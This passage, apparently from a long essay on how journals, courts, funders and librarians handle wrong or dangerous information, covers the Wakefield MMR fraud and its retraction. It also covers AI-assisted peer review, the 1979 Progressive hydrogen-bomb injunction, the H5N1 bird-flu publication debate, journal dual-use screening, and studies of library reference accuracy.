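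The defence is therefore partly right. A good journal probably catches considerably more faults than its average reviewer does, particularly those an expert can see in the text of a paper, but it doesn't help with faults that don't appear there.

### The paper on the MMR vaccine

On 28 February 1998 the Lancet published a five-page paper by Andrew Wakefield and 12 co-authors at the Royal Free hospital and medical school in London. It described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental problems, and proposed that they had a new syndrome. The parents of eight linked the start of these problems to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield reported that the first behavioural symptoms in those eight children appeared an average of 6.3 days after the injection.

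Horton told the GMC that the normal practice would have been three outside reviewers and a statistician. Nobody can confirm what happened, because the reviewers' reports no longer exist. Horton recalled that all of them found the syndrome original and worth publishing, and that there was concern about the parents' testimony on the vaccine. After peer review, The Lancet rejected a second paper from the same group, a laboratory study meant to link a component of the vaccine to the syndrome.

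The editors considered asking the authors to cut the parents' testimony from the first paper, but kept it and added warnings. The authors wrote that they "did not prove an association". The journal labelled the article an "early report" and commissioned a commentary from Robert Chen and Frank DeStefano, vaccine specialists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Chen and DeStefano checked the claim well in their commentary. They noted that about 600,000 British children a year received a first dose of MMR, mostly at the age when autism first shows, so some cases were bound to follow the vaccine by chance. The children had come to a group known for its interest in the vaccine, and this selection would exaggerate any link. Parents might misremember dates. In almost all the cases, the behavioural changes had come before the bowel symptoms that supposedly caused them. Chen and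 DeStefano also warned that such concerns "may snowball into societal tragedies" if the media confused association with cause.

Few members of the public were going to read the paper. The Royal Free launched it at a press conference. Horton said speakers there made statements "radically different" from those in the paper. In a comment below the transcript at LeftBrainRightBrain, the journalist Brian Deer adds that in a video released to the press, Wakefield called four times for MMR to be suspended. Deer also rejects Horton's claim that the vaccine was incidental to the paper, because the first finding was about the vaccine.

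The reviewers and commentators noticed most of the problems a reader could find in the paper itself. They missed the problems in the children's medical records and in Wakefield's finances. *How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed* (Deer, 2011) reports that a solicitor preparing a lawsuit against the vaccine's makers had hired Wakefield two years before publication. Wakefield eventually earned £435,643 plus expenses from this work, and his paper did not disclose it. Campaigners against the vaccine had steered several of the families to him.

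Deer later compared the records with the printed tables. Child 11 had his first symptoms a month before his vaccination, but the paper put them a week after it. Child 1 had been "pale" and "possibly" feverish some days after the injection, and a doctor had noted delirium with a question mark. The paper reported delirium as the child's first behavioural symptom of autism. It described nine children as having regressive autism, in which a child loses skills already learned, but only one clearly had it.

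The dates had also changed between drafts. The hospital's records showed that 11 of the 12 families blamed the vaccine, with up to four months between injection and symptoms. A draft circulated six months before publication listed nine families and a maximum of 56 days. The Lancet printed eight families and a maximum of 14 days. Leaving out parents who blamed the vaccine made the case against it look stronger, because the remaining parents reported symptoms sooner after the injection. A reviewer with only the final version could not have seen that these families had been left out.

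*Wakefield's article linking MMR with autism was fraudulent*, a BMJ editorial by Godlee, Smith and Marcovitch (2011), concluded that none of the 12 cases was free of misrepresentation or undisclosed alteration. Wakefield has repeatedly denied wrongdoing. The editorial cites a remark by Arnold Relman, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, that science is intensely sceptical about error but "totally trusting about the possibility of fraud".

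Wakefield alone wrote the final version, and the GMC heard that his twelve co-authors did not even know which child was which in the anonymised tables, so they were a weaker check than their number suggests. The co-authors, reviewers, editors and commentators all depended on Wakefield's summary of the records. Three more reviewers would not have fixed this common-cause failure, because they would have depended on the same summary.

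Knowing about the lawsuit might have helped Wakefield's reviewers a little. Lippert and colleagues surveyed 218 reviewers at an emergency medicine journal, and nearly all said they read authors' financial disclosures. Most said they would read a paper more carefully if its lead author had ties to industry. Yet most said their recommendation would stay the same unless they found a flaw in the design or statistics, and the worst flaws in Wakefield's paper were not visible in either.

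### Twelve years of later checks

| Date | What happened | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|
| March 1998 | The Lancet prints letters from public health specialists worried about the paper's effects | Weeks |
| 2 May 1998 | The Lancet publishes a 14-year study that found no evidence of a link | 9 weeks |
| 2003–4 | UK vaccination falls to a low of 80% | 5 to 6 years |
| February 2004 | Deer publishes his first findings in the Sunday Times | 6 years |
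| 2004 | Ten of the 13 authors retract the interpretation that the vaccine might be to blame | 6 years |
| July 2007 | The GMC begins its hearing | 9 years |
| 28 January 2010 | The GMC panel gives its findings against Wakefield | Nearly 12 years |
| 2 February 2010 | The Lancet retracts the whole paper | Nearly 12 years |
| January 2011 | The BMJ publishes Deer's comparison with the medical records | Nearly 13 years |

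Other researchers were the quickest to respond. The study of May 1998 was the first of several that failed to find a link, and more followed in 1999, 2001 and 2002. They answered the question that mattered to parents, whether the vaccine caused autism. Vaccination still fell, to a low of 80% according to Godlee and colleagues. The World Health Organization recommended 95% to stop measles spreading. In 2008 health authorities declared measles endemic in England and Wales for the first time in 14 years.

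CIDRAP News' *Report says 1998 vaccine-autism study was fraud* (2011) states flatly that the Lancet report triggered the decline. The timing supports this, but the figures can't separate the paper's effect from the effects of the press conference and years of alarming coverage. Godlee and colleagues also blame "unbalanced media reporting" and a weak response from government and the medical profession. Without the Lancet's name, the press conference would probably have attracted much less attention.

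The partial retraction of 2004 withdrew the interpretation but left the descriptions of the children in the scientific record. It could have led to a proper inquiry. Deer took his allegations to Horton first, expecting him to call for one. Godlee, the BMJ's editor, writes in *Institutional and editorial misconduct in the MMR scare* (2011) that Horton, Wakefield, his co-authors and their former institution publicly denied all but one of the allegations after a 48-hour "scramble" that was no real investigation. The BMJ was falsely reassured. The reputation of everyone who vouched for the paper depended on it, so their agreement was weak evidence. Medical Xpress (2011) quoted Godlee as saying that editors can "fail to adequately distance themselves from work they have published".

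The GMC could requisition the children's records, which no reviewer, researcher or journalist could do, but it needed Deer's reporting to start its inquiry. Its panel sat for 217 days, at an estimated cost, according to Godlee, of £6 million, and examined whether the research had been ethical. Deer needed the records that came out at the hearing to finish his own investigation into whether the research was true.

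Six years passed between Deer's first report and the full retraction. Godlee notes that other major frauds had unravelled within a year of someone raising the alarm, and that Wakefield's influence spread abroad mainly after 2004.

Errors can come to light much faster if the evidence is public. *Is Cybermedicine Killing You?* describes a mistaken review that made headlines worldwide. The review came from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of earlier studies. A journalist contacted Gunther Eysenbach, who edited a journal in the field and had read many of the studies in the review, and he said it seemed flawed. Within about ten days researchers were warning one another about it on mailing lists. Press attention had spread Wakefield's claim, but here it brought in people who could refute the review. Anyone could look up the studies behind it, while the records of Wakefield's 12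 children were confidential.

### What a retraction does

A retraction is a public notice that a journal no longer stands behind a paper. The Lancet published *Retraction—Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (2010) five days after the GMC panel's findings. The retraction was based mainly on two false claims in the paper: that the children were "consecutively referred" (sent by doctors one after another, without selection) and that an ethics committee had approved the investigations. The notice did not mention altered case histories. Godlee and colleagues complained that these narrow grounds let believers keep thinking the science was sound, and hoped that the word "fraud" would end that.

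Retraction did not stop people citing the paper. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) reports 643 citations before the retraction and 820 in a roughly equal period afterwards. Many of the later ones surely mention the paper as a famous fraud, so this is weak evidence that scientists still believed it. A less notorious example may be more worrying. The New England Journal of Medicine retracted a 2013 article in 2018, and other authors had cited it 712 more times by 2022. Houghton argues that most citations of retracted papers build on the work as if it were still valid.

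Smaller corrections are even less likely to reach readers. In one survey that Houghton cites, 33% of oncologists said they did not read published corrections, and although 59% had noticed an error, only 13% had ever reported one.

Retractions for fraud have increased dramatically, but Houghton finds it hard to say whether fraud is rising or detection is improving. Editors and institutions are also reluctant to retract papers because retractions reflect badly on them. A journal may have few retractions because its reviewers are careful or because its editors aren't looking for problems.

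### AI models as reviewers

AI models can now read a manuscript in seconds, sometimes with good results. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) collects several examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 found about 53% of the errors that researchers had planted in papers, a higher share than the BMJ's reviewers found, though the errors were different. Another model found a tenfold arithmetic mistake that human reviewers had missed in a published study of flame retardants.

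Four models assessed 22 manuscripts submitted to a surgical journal. Human reviewers rejected 15, and no model rejected more than two. An editor could reasonably use such a model to list possible errors, but an editor who let it decide which manuscripts to accept would have published far more of them.

Tsybulnik and colleagues had three models score 20 published trials against CONSORT, a standard checklist of what a trial report should contain. The average score was 80.8% from ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. At a pass mark of 90%, ChatGPT-4o would have passed five of the trials and the other two models none. The models agreed on plainly stated items, such as a trial's objectives, and disagreed most on matters of judgement, including whether the authors had properly explained why a trial stopped.

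No human expert scored the same trials, so the study can't show which model was right. None of the three models was among the strongest available when the study came out in September 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, a journal that relied on a single model would be choosing how strict to be, perhaps without realising it.

Authors can use AI too. Öztürk, Karahan and Günay (2025) asked 14 evaluators to act as journal editors and judge a manuscript written by GPT-4o. Two would have accepted it and six would have rejected it. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that reviewers can expect more papers that are quick to write but take just as long to check.

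An AI reviewer is most useful for catching errors that people miss. It checks every sum in a long table, which a tired reviewer skips. But a model that receives only the manuscript shares the limitation that mattered most in reviewing the 1998 Lancet paper that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. It would have needed child 11's hospital discharge summary to find out that he fell ill before his vaccination.

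## The hydrogen bomb article and the bird flu papers: editors facing dangerous facts

Peer reviewers look for mistakes, so they offer little protection against a paper that is dangerous because it is right. An editor who receives hazardous information has to decide whether anyone should print it. Editors faced that decision publicly in 1979, over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, and again in 2011, over two scientific papers on bird flu. Both times, officials tried to keep the details out of print, but the details came out within about seven months.

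### A magazine asks the government to check its facts

The Progressive was a small left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. In 1978 its editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, commissioned the freelancer Howard Morland to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. Morland spent six months on the work, touring the Department of Energy's weapons plants with its permission and interviewing people who worked there. He had no security clearance and had taken only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, but he produced a description of how a hydrogen bomb works.

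Day sent drafts to outside readers. One of them, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a professor there. Rathjens called the magazine and urged the editors not to publish. When they dismissed the idea, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy.

Day also sent the department a copy himself. Judge Robert Warren (1979) found in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that it arrived on 27 February 1979 with a letter asking officials to verify the article's technical accuracy. The department had no good reply, because correcting the article would improve it and objecting to it would suggest that Morland had got it right.

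On 1 March the department's chief lawyer objected, telling Day and Knoll by telephone that the article contained Restricted Data, the legal category for information about the design of nuclear weapons. The next day an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the magazine could print the rest. The magazine's lawyer answered on 7 March that it would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained a court order, and the government sued the following day. President Carter, a nuclear engineer by training, had approved the plan with a handwritten "Good move, proceed", according to The Bulwark's *Do You Want to Know a Secret?* (2023).

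Morland said he had used only unclassified sources, but this did not settle the legal question. *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of free speech, explains that information about nuclear weapons is "born secret". It is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, and only the Department of Energy can release it.

### The injunction

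American courts very rarely forbid a publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article was different because the Pentagon Papers dealt with past events, while Morland described a weapon in current use, and Congress had passed a law specifically against disclosing such designs. He issued a temporary order on 9 March and, on 26 March, a preliminary injunction that would last until the case was decided.

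He did not believe that a reader could build the weapon from the article. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, because it takes a large industry and a group of talented scientists. He feared that a medium-sized country with both could save time by avoiding dead ends. He gave an example of one from the late 1930s, when French physicists left an elementary idea out of an equation and no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American explosion.

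Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, though a later court could correct him, while wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war, which could not be undone. He called this a "disparity of risk" and ruled for the government.

The comparison leaves out how likely each mistake was. A judge who looked only at the worst possible outcome could ban almost any article about weapons, since nearly all have some tiny chance of helping someone cause it. Warren found that publication could materially shorten the time some countries needed to build a hydrogen bomb, but he did not estimate by how much, and the case for the injunction depended on that.

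He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. But the editors saw the details as their evidence. Knoll wanted to show that the secrecy did not work, and a design worked out by an amateur would show this better than any general complaint. Readers could not judge that claim if the design were cut from the article.

Warren, who was not an expert himself, had to choose between experts who disagreed. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore that the public literature did not contain the concepts in the manuscript. For the defence, Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at a government laboratory, disputed the government's technical arguments. Warren declined to appoint a panel of independent experts because he thought it would only add more opinions, and he relied on written statements without letting either side cross-examine the other's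 witnesses. Knoll, Day and Morland could not read some of the evidence against them because they had refused security clearances, which would have obliged them to keep quiet.

On the morning of 26 March Warren made one last attempt at a settlement. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to resolve the matter outside court, so he offered them a mediation panel of two weapons scientists, two journalists and, as chair, a lawyer or retired judge. He gave them until two o'clock to accept. The offer failed, and he issued the injunction the same day.

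### Secret reports on an open shelf

The defence argued from the start that any diligent person could find what Morland had found. In May 1979 the defence gained much stronger evidence. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, had found a secret report on hydrogen bomb design on the public shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that developed the first atomic bombs.

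Between 1971 and 1976 the government declassified nearly 1.5 million old documents, some of them by mistake. *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, blames the errors on short cuts and on reviewers who lacked training in classification or did not understand the documents. The public had access to one very sensitive document from July 1975 until May 1979, and nobody recorded who read or copied it.

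A second report, GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979), found that reviewers had wrongly declassified about 6% of one group of documents that officials rechecked. The same rate across the whole programme would mean about 90,000 mistakes, although officials may have rechecked a group they already suspected. An expert who had taken part in the review called the release of one document the most serious breach of security since the Second World War, but the department seemed in no hurry to get it back.

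The magazine asked Warren to lift the ban. Both sides agreed that one of two misfiled reports contained everything the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Warren refused in his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), dated 15 June. He held that an accidental release did not put the reports "in the public domain" in the legal sense. Librarians had removed them from the shelves once officials noticed the mistake, but he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read them before then.

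That ruling may be sound law, but it has little bearing on the danger. A spy who had copied the report in 1976 would have had the information whatever its legal status. Warren was protecting a secret without knowing whether the countries he worried about already had it.

### How the ban ended

The lawsuit also revealed information. Physicists at the government's Argonne National Laboratory complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that officials, by fighting the article so hard, had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct. Nobody could have learned this from unclassified sources. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it, including The Daily Californian, a student paper in Berkeley, which published the full text on 13 June in defiance of a court order.

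Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had organised a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, and the winner would be the first person whose design the Department of Energy classified. In August he wrote a letter to another senator describing what he had worked out from public sources, and sent copies to newspapers. The department classified this letter too, and obtained an order against The Daily Californian. On 16 September a different paper, the Madison Press Connection, printed the letter, and several others threatened to do the same.

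The government then dropped the case, because an order against one magazine could no longer keep the secret. By The Bulwark's count, the ban had lasted six months and 19 days. The Progressive had obeyed Warren's order, but the order had no effect on the editor of a small newspaper across town, who defeated it by publishing a different document.

The Progressive published Morland's article in its November issue. A month later it printed his corrections, which drew partly on Hansen's letter and on one of the misfiled reports. The government had delayed the article by half a year, during which Morland gained better sources.

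### Can harmless facts add up to a dangerous article?

The government argued that the article was dangerous because it explained certain concepts together for the first time. That argument would have applied even if every fact in the article were public. Warren agreed that Morland had needed skill to ask the right questions and to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He dismissed the magazine and newspaper articles that the defence submitted as vague and speculative, whereas he considered Morland's accurate and complete.

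An article can save its readers a great deal of work without containing any new ideas, just by selecting the right ones. Suppose public sources contain 30 plausible ideas about how a device works, and three of them are right. There are 4,060 ways to pick three ideas from 30, and a correct article identifies the right combination. If officials then sue over that article but not over others, they also tell readers which combination to believe.

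The defence could reply that physicists can rule out most combinations on paper in an afternoon, so they do not test them blindly. Experts disagreed on this point in affidavits printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. One wrote that the article would spare a country "a substantial investment of time and resources", while another found nothing in it that did not follow from well-known physical principles. The printed version blanks out the name of one topic but keeps the statement that every textbook on the subject covers it.

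Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Morland and Hansen were amateurs, so their success suggests that the work was not very hard. But Rathjens had for years challenged his graduate students to design a workable hydrogen bomb, and none had managed it. Warren pointed out that only five countries had the bomb, which fits his view that the idea was hard to find, but the expense of building one could explain this equally well.

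Bill Lueders, who later edited The Progressive, argues in The Bulwark that more countries have since acquired nuclear weapons with no help from Morland. That is probably true, but nobody outside those countries' weapons programmes can check what their scientists read.

Assembling public facts seems able to create a new danger, and its size depends on what else the reader needs. A state that could afford a hydrogen bomb could also afford physicists to work out the design, so the article was least useful to those most able to build one. The argument is stronger for a weapon that a few people could make cheaply, because missing knowledge may be their main obstacle. In its 1979 brief to Warren, the Federation of American Scientists warned that genetic engineering might one day reveal "means of destruction that ought not be published".

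### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two research teams submitted papers about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the death rate at 60%, although critics think this is too high because people with mild infections may never see a doctor. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted to Nature. Each team had modified the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might behave in people.

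Both bird flu papers were dual-use research, which has legitimate uses but can also be misused to cause harm. Health officials might use the findings to recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but someone else might use them to make one.

The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the papers. The board consists mostly of scientists, and its members hold security clearances. Holtcamp's *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) reports that in December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals print the conclusions but leave out key details, which would go only to researchers who needed them. The board could only advise, but the journals and both teams agreed. *Science* insisted on a written plan for getting the details to every responsible scientist who asked.

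This was a proposal for vetted access, in which someone checks who a person is and why they want the information before sharing it. A printed journal cannot do this because every subscriber receives the same pages, so someone had to run a separate system to decide which flu researchers in which countries qualified.

Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". American policy was also an obstacle. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018), Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who each served on the board for nine years, describe a 1985 presidential directive under which the results of basic research are either classified or free to publish, with nothing in between. Officials could hardly classify work that both teams had done in ordinary, open laboratories.

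### The board changes its mind

While publication was on hold, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop work on H5N1 for 60 days, and later extended the pause. In February 2012 the WHO brought scientists and health officials from 11 countries to Geneva, where 22 of them signed a letter calling for full publication. The American government then asked its board to look at revised versions of both papers, with more information about how the modified viruses spread.

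At the end of March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. It approved the second paper on the condition that it not appear "as currently written", according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

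The members had come to think that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed, and they had learned that their preferred compromise was impossible, which left them to choose between printing everything and printing nothing useful. We can't tell from the votes how much each of these mattered. The new information had not convinced everyone, since six members still objected to releasing Fouchier's results. The board also asked the government to develop a way of giving scientists controlled access to sensitive findings, which it probably would not have done if it thought the problem had gone away.

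In 2013 the Journal of Infectious Diseases decided on its own to withhold part of a discovery. Californian researchers had found what looked like a new form of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise it. The journal published the discovery without the genetic sequence and promised to keep the sequence confidential until there was an antidote. Later work showed that existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin. Imperiale and Casadevall think withholding the sequence was responsible, given what people believed at the time, but they point out that it also stopped other scientists from checking the claim or starting on a treatment. If more scientists had seen the data, they might have found the mistake sooner.

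The botulinum case shows that checking for truth and guarding against misuse can conflict. Open data helped researchers expose a bad Cochrane review within days, while the faults in the Lancet's MMR paper stayed hidden for years because the records behind it were confidential. An editor who deliberately withholds a sequence as a precaution also makes the work harder to check.

### What journals do with ordinary manuscripts

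These cases were famous partly because they were unusual. In 2003 a group of 32 journal editors agreed that an editor might sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits, and should ask for changes or refuse to print it. They gave no rules for making that judgment. Ten years later, hardly any journal had refused a paper for that reason.

The American Society for Microbiology has one of the most careful systems. Its journals publish a lot of research on dangerous germs, and Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, a report from Stanford, describe how they screen it:

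1. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of germs and toxins on a government list.
2. People also go through the manuscript with a set of questions about how someone might misuse it.
3. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reads the paper.
4. The editor may then pass it to a committee that includes current and former members of the national biosecurity board.

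These layers are fairly independent, since a keyword search and a person with a questionnaire tend to miss different things. Yet the society's journals had never rejected a paper or removed details from one over dual-use concerns, though they had sometimes printed an editorial alongside a paper.

Few other journals had any system. Holtcamp reports that David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7%, or about 12 journals, had a written policy. About nine had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use", and another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two kinds of peer review. More than half of the journals did not reply, and editors without a policy were probably less likely to answer, so the true share may be lower.

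Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected figures from publishers and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research. The table combines these figures with results from two studies that Holtcamp describes, in which researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) looked through the paperwork of existing projects.

| Who screened | What they screened | Flagged for a closer look | Stopped over security |
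|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | 16,000 manuscripts after the 2003 agreement | 3 | 0 |
| Nature Publishing Group | 74,000 biology manuscripts, 2005–08 | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | Grant applications up to the end of 2006 | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | Grant applications, 2009 to early 2014 | 2 | 0 (both failed on scientific merit) |
| NIH researchers | 3,444 progress reports from 2009 | 2.9%, about 100 | Not part of the study |
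| NIH researchers | 734 laboratory registrations, 2004–08 | 1.6%, about 12 | 0 judged readily usable for harm |

The NIH researchers, who were looking specifically for dual-use work, flagged one progress report in 34, while the Nature group flagged about one manuscript in 2,600. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because the study of progress reports counted anything with dual-use potential.

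The record since then is similar. In 2017 the microbiology society told the National Academies that 0.04% of its manuscripts each year mentioned an agent on the government's dual-use list, and that it had rejected none of them solely for that reason. Between 2005 and 2012 the national board reviewed six manuscripts, and journals published all six.

In 2005 the US health department asked the journal Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences to drop a paper on how terrorists might poison the milk supply. The journal had already sent proofs to reporters, on condition that they wait before writing about it. Its representatives met officials to hear their objections, but the Academy's council still published the paper as originally accepted, with a commentary by the Academy's president.

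### Did the filter do little, or had others already acted?

If journals almost never stop a paper, they may simply be a weak safeguard. Many editors did not know what to look for. Holtcamp reports that in 2001 the Journal of Virology published mouse virus research that raised fears about smallpox, and neither its authors nor its editors had access to the classified information that might have helped them judge the risk. Imperiale and Casadevall consider journals "often poorly equipped" for these decisions. They add that the official definition of worrying research depends on what someone can "reasonably" anticipate, which most scientists and editors cannot judge.

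Editors also have reasons to publish. Scientists need publications for their careers, and a rejection at the last stage wastes years of work that may be useful to medicine. By then colleagues have often heard the results at conferences or read a draft, so rejecting the paper achieves less than it seems to.

However, if screening stops no manuscripts, there may have been none dangerous enough to stop. If one manuscript in 50,000 were too dangerous to print, the 16,000 microbiology manuscripts would probably have included none. None of the figures on dual-use screening come from tests with planted examples, like those done on peer review, so they show how often journals flagged manuscripts but not how often they should have.

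Other people may also have acted earlier, and in nuclear physics they clearly did. Most American research on nuclear weapons is classified, so the people who know the most about bomb design do not submit their work to magazines. When they have come close, the government has stepped in early. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb that Hans Bethe had written for Scientific American. The magazine changed the text and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. Bethe later gave evidence against Morland's article. The Progressive's case reached a court because Morland was an outsider and none of these arrangements covered him.

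In biology there is less evidence that anyone acted earlier. The government had paid for both H5N1 studies, and no funder or laboratory committee had stopped them before the papers reached the journals. The Wellcome Trust's checks on grant applications found almost as little as the journals' checks on manuscripts. Rappert finds this remarkable because after 2001 the United States spent billions of extra dollars on defence against biological weapons, much of it on the work most likely to cause concern.

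Scientists may have censored themselves before anyone else had to. The Californian botulinum researchers chose not to release their sequence, and Imperiale and Casadevall cite surveys suggesting that young scientists may avoid controversial areas of virology. Journals have no record of research that was never begun, so no one knows how much scientists hold back. Some of this restraint is probably excessive, since the same areas also produce vaccines and early warnings.

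Both explanations are therefore partly right, but for different subjects. Classification was the main safeguard for information about nuclear weapons, and editors were a weak last check. In biology, the journals' own screening did little, and the earlier checks were also weak until embarrassment over the H5N1 papers led people to strengthen them.

On 29 March 2012, as the board was reconsidering the papers, the White House issued a policy that moved the main check to the start of a project. Agencies had to review research they funded on any of 15 dangerous germs and toxins, and scientists had to plan how to reduce the risks. If a plan was not good enough, the agency could ask the scientists to leave details out of their papers, classify the work or stop paying for it. From 2014 to 2017, the government paused funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In May 2025, a presidential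 order suspended federal funding for such experiments again and told officials to revise or replace a broader policy issued a year earlier.

A funder, unlike an editor, can stop an experiment before there is anything to leak. But the 2012 policy did not cover privately funded research, and American rules do not bind scientists working abroad with foreign funding. Imperiale and Casadevall also worry that reviewers who work from a list of germs will overlook threats not on it. If a cautious journal rejects their paper, scientists can now post their results online before peer review or pay a predatory journal to print them.

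## The library reference desk: accurate answers and dangerous questions

Once a publisher or journal has printed something, a librarian may be the last person who can affect whether a reader finds it. Librarians choose what the library buys, and they answer questions at the reference desk, usually by finding a source that contains the answer. The desk is the closest thing the older system had to a chatbot, because a reader could ask a question and leave with an answer. Researchers have tested reference desks by sending people to ask questions with known answers, and a few have asked for things that a librarian might refuse to provide.

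### Choosing books and answering questions

No library can afford everything, so librarians have to leave out most books. Lester Asheim argued in 1953 that a selector looks for reasons to keep a book, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it (Tudor, Moore and Byrne, *Silence in the Stacks*, 2023). Neither normally checks the book's facts. Many librarians rely on published reviews and also buy what readers ask for. When the sociologist Marjorie Fiske interviewed Californian librarians in the 1950s, two-thirds of those in public libraries talked about balancing quality against demand, and demand weighed far more (*The Fiske Report*, In the Library with the Lead Pipe, 2010).

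Readers sometimes ask for bad books. *Attitudes of UK Librarians and Librarianship Students to Ethical Issues* (Ball and Oppenheim, 2005) reports that 66% of 100 librarians favoured ordering a diet book that reviewers had called harmful to health. One suggested telling readers that experts had reservations about it. Another asked, "who are we to decide what readers can and can't read?" Most of these librarians would probably also approve a popular canning guide that gave a dangerously short heating time.

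A reference librarian first asks what the reader needs, because people often begin with a vaguer question than the one they want answered. Someone who asks for books about vegetables may want to know how long to heat a jar of beans. The librarian then looks for a suitable source. Bunge's *Ethics and the Reference Librarian* lists the librarian's duties and puts competence first. A competent librarian helps a reader find and use a medical book but does not interpret it or recommend a treatment. She also warns that the library may not have the latest information and that it may be better to ask a doctor.

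Librarians usually cannot tell whether a book is right. Whitlatch's *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* cites Patrick Wilson's argument that judging a text takes expertise in its subject, which nobody can have in every subject readers ask about. The librarians in Whitlatch's own study said they knew the subject well in only about half their exchanges with readers. If the standard handbook gives the wrong heating time, a diligent librarian will find that time and pass it on.

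### The 55 percent rule

In 1986 Peter Hernon and Charles McClure published a test of 26 American libraries that held federal government documents. Tewell (2010), in *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*, explains that graduate students posed as ordinary readers and asked 15 questions at each library, seven to general reference librarians and eight to specialists in government documents. The librarians answered 241 of the 390 questions correctly, or 62%, and the specialists did only slightly better than the generalists.

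Earlier tests of this kind had found accuracy of 50% or a little more, and Hernon and McClure combined the results into a "55 percent rule". They also found that librarians rarely spent more than five minutes on a question. They asked whether libraries should keep spending so much on a service with this record.

Whitlatch reports that, of the 149 failures, librarians gave wrong information in 96 cases, said they didn't know and offered no referral in 30, and wrongly claimed that the library had no suitable source in 23. About a quarter of all the questions therefore received wrong information. This is more dangerous than hearing "I don't know" because the person may go home and use the answer, such as a wrong heating time, instead of asking elsewhere.

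The 55 percent rule shocked librarians, who soon raised objections. One objection was that the score depends on the questions. For *Whatever happened to “Always Cite the Source?”*, Agosto and Anderton telephoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada with five easy questions, including the date of Valentine's Day and the population of Montana. The librarians got 93.6 percent right. In a Canadian study that used hard questions about recent news, librarians got 34 percent right. Hubbertz, a critic of the rule, pointed out that researchers tend to drop questions that nearly everyone or nearly no one can answer, which pushes the average towards the middle.

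This objection is convincing. Librarians have no single accuracy rate, and the objection applies equally to accuracy scores for AI answers. But it doesn't excuse the failures that Hernon and McClure found, because every library they tested could have located the answers through its own catalogue.

The test questions were also untypical. Whitlatch studied 257 exchanges at five academic libraries in California, and only 11% were requests for a specific fact. Most readers wanted material on a subject or help with using the library. The tests therefore concentrated on a small and slightly less familiar part of the librarians' work, but someone about to can vegetables needs the librarian to get the facts right.

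A third objection concerns how referrals are scored. In 1983 researchers asked 40 questions at each of 60 library outlets in Maryland and counted only complete, correct answers as successes, which gave a success rate of 55%. In *The Myth of Half Right Reference*, Dudak counts the same 2,400 results again, and treats pointing to the right book or sending the reader to another institution as correct too. The score rises to 80.7%, with 15.9% incorrect and the rest partly right.

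Dudak's recount is a little generous. It includes 175 cases in which the librarian gave no answer and sent the reader elsewhere, and the figures do not show whether those readers found an answer. But treating a referral as an error was a mistake, because a reader sent to a food scientist is safer than one who gets a confident guess.

The table separates wrong answers from other failures. The third row is a study by Paskoff that Agosto and Anderton describe.

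| Test | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernon and McClure | 390 on government documents | 62% | 25% | 14% |
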